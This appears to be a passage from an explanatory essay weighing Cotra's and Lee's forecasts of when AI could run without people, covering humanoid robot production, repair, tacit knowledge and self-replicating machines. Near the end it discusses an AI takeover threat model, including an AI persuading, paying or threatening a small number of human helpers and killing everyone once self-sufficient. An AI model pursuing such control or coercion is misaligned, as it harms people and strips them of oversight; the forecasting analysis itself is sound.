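Lee thinks that after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, it will take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra replied that if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year, it would be sensible to forecast that the trend would continue. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he didn't think the same was true of repairs.

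Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that the first part to run out would be reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs between 20 and 40 reducers. The design they studied has six of a type called planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year. If all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for 500,000 robots, about ten times the expected output for 2026. Suppliers could expand, since making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip manufacturing. But a robot with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

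Denain and Rivière then imagined that demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027 because they can do most manual work. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more elsewhere. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They didn't account for robots helping to build more robots, which would speed up production later. IDC, which doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability, expects about 510,000 in 2030.

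Suppose factories make 5 million robots in 2031 and output doubles every year after that. The total passes 100 million during 2035, just in time for Cotra's forecast. But this requires robots to become good enough by the end of 2027, and it assumes that none wear out. If production levels off, the number of working robots settles at annual output multiplied by each robot's lifespan in years. Making 10 million a year sustains 100 million working robots if each lasts ten years, but only 10 million if each lasts one. Lee's doubts about durability are therefore also a reason to doubt that there will be enough robots.

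Binder is more optimistic about growth after that point. He used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each holds. Today the supply of workers limits how many factories are worth building. If machines did all the work, the economy could put much more of its output into building more machines. Binder calculates that the economy could then double roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. He assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work.

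He also considers what would happen if one task in twenty still needed people. Production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. This is a good argument that a few remaining human tasks wouldn't prevent rapid growth, but if everyone died, any production that relied on those tasks would stop. An economy could therefore grow faster than any in history and still be far from self-sufficient.

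Lee expects people to keep doing the last few tasks for a long time. A robot bolted to a factory floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, if someone puts a box of parts next to it. As long as this is true, companies have little reason to pay for a machine that can fetch the box.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a large population of good robots would have to know what to do. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and never write down.

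Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on these tasks, because automating them is profitable. She added that future AI might be good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though it would do each task badly at first.

Lee questioned the first answer, asking whether human labor really limits chip production. He argued that replacing workers would save thousands of salaries but might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra replied that the greater benefit would be more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply. Collier added that a lack of trained staff holds back attempts to build factories in the United States. Lee agreed that extra factories would be profitable but suspected that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle to building them. If he is right, companies have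 the most reason to automate tacit knowledge, which is also the hardest kind to pass on.

Companies have less incentive to automate work further up the supply chain. Few would train an AI just to make one obscure valve for one type of machine, yet a self-sufficient AI would need thousands of such parts. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these tasks, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time.

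Her second answer requires AI to get much better at learning on the job, and to learn quickly. If AIs took decades to relearn how to make chips, most existing chips would probably have failed by then.

### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra doesn't think humanoid robots are the only way AI could keep running without people. Superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She suggested in her essay that AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines, which would replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

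Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself quickly from simple ingredients, but not that anyone can turn such a thing into a computer, or that a superintelligence could work out how in a few years. Lee compared the problem with flight, where engineers can build airliners but are nowhere close to building an artificial bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. He thought that smart enough AI would probably find a way eventually, but that it might need a different kind of technology that took decades to develop.

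Robot production figures are not relevant to this route. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, which helps explain why her forecast is so much earlier than Lee's.

### AI that still needs some people

Self-sufficiency is the end of a long scale. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra marks three points that any industry could reach:

- Adequacy: machines can produce something, however slowly, without any people.
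- Parity: taking away the AI would slow production more than taking away the people.
- Supremacy: taking away the people would increase production, because they only get in the way.

No major industry has reached even the first stage, adequacy. Tractors let each farmer grow much more, but farms still can't grow crops without people. Chess has reached the third stage, since a human partner no longer helps a computer win. To be self-sufficient, AI production, which includes everything from power plants to chip factories, must reach at least adequacy and run fast enough to replace whatever wears out.

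Another way to measure AI's dependence on people is to count the workers it needs. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. There seems to be no public count. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are essential, and it leaves out the miners, electricians and toolmakers the company relies on. Data centres need comparatively few staff once they are running, so most of the people AI depends on probably work further up the supply chain.

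As AI needs fewer people, those people may also need less skill. Cotra described an AI population that survives with the help of a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thought something like this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be in Chile. Lee's figure is about the same as Cotra's guess for today, so AI would still need roughly as many people as it does now, but they would no longer need to understand the work.

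The number of people an AI needs affects who holds power. An AI that needed 20 million helpers would have to recruit about one person in 400, across many countries and trades, and governments would almost certainly notice. If it needed only a thousand, it would have to persuade, pay or threaten just one person in eight million. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so its dependence would protect people from that outcome, but it wouldn't guarantee them any say in how the AI treated them.

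### What the next few years could show

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that should change their minds, although neither set exact thresholds.

| What to measure | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Output keeps doubling as buyers put them to ordinary work | Output stalls once theme parks and laboratories have enough |
| Repair | Robots run for months between cheap repairs | Robots still go back to the factory every few weeks |
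| Hands | Steady improvement, or simple grippers prove good enough | Little progress despite heavy spending |
| General-purpose control | Robots cope with unfamiliar places and tasks | Each new task needs its own long training |
| AI's supply chain | The number of people it needs falls quickly | Machines do 95 to 99% of each job and people do the rest |

Lee and Cotra differ over how much humanoid robots matter. Lee regards them as the best early warning, because a company would buy one mainly to do what a specialised machine can't. If robotics advanced quickly but factories still made few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential. Cotra would count any machine that took over human work in the supply chain.

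Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. By that standard, the tripling of output in 2026 counts somewhat against him. But he was thinking of cheap, reliable robots that could do most tasks. Denain and Rivière call the current trend anomalous because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The evidence against him would be much stronger if the share going to factories and warehouses rose from 18% to more than half, especially if the same companies placed repeat orders.

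The owner of a data centre could run a more direct test by locking the doors, leaving robots and spare parts inside, and recording how long the computers kept running before a person had to go in. Owners of chip factories and power stations could do the same. Even a year without human help would not show whether the mines and thousands of suppliers could run without people, but it would measure how long robots can handle repairs, which is now a guess.
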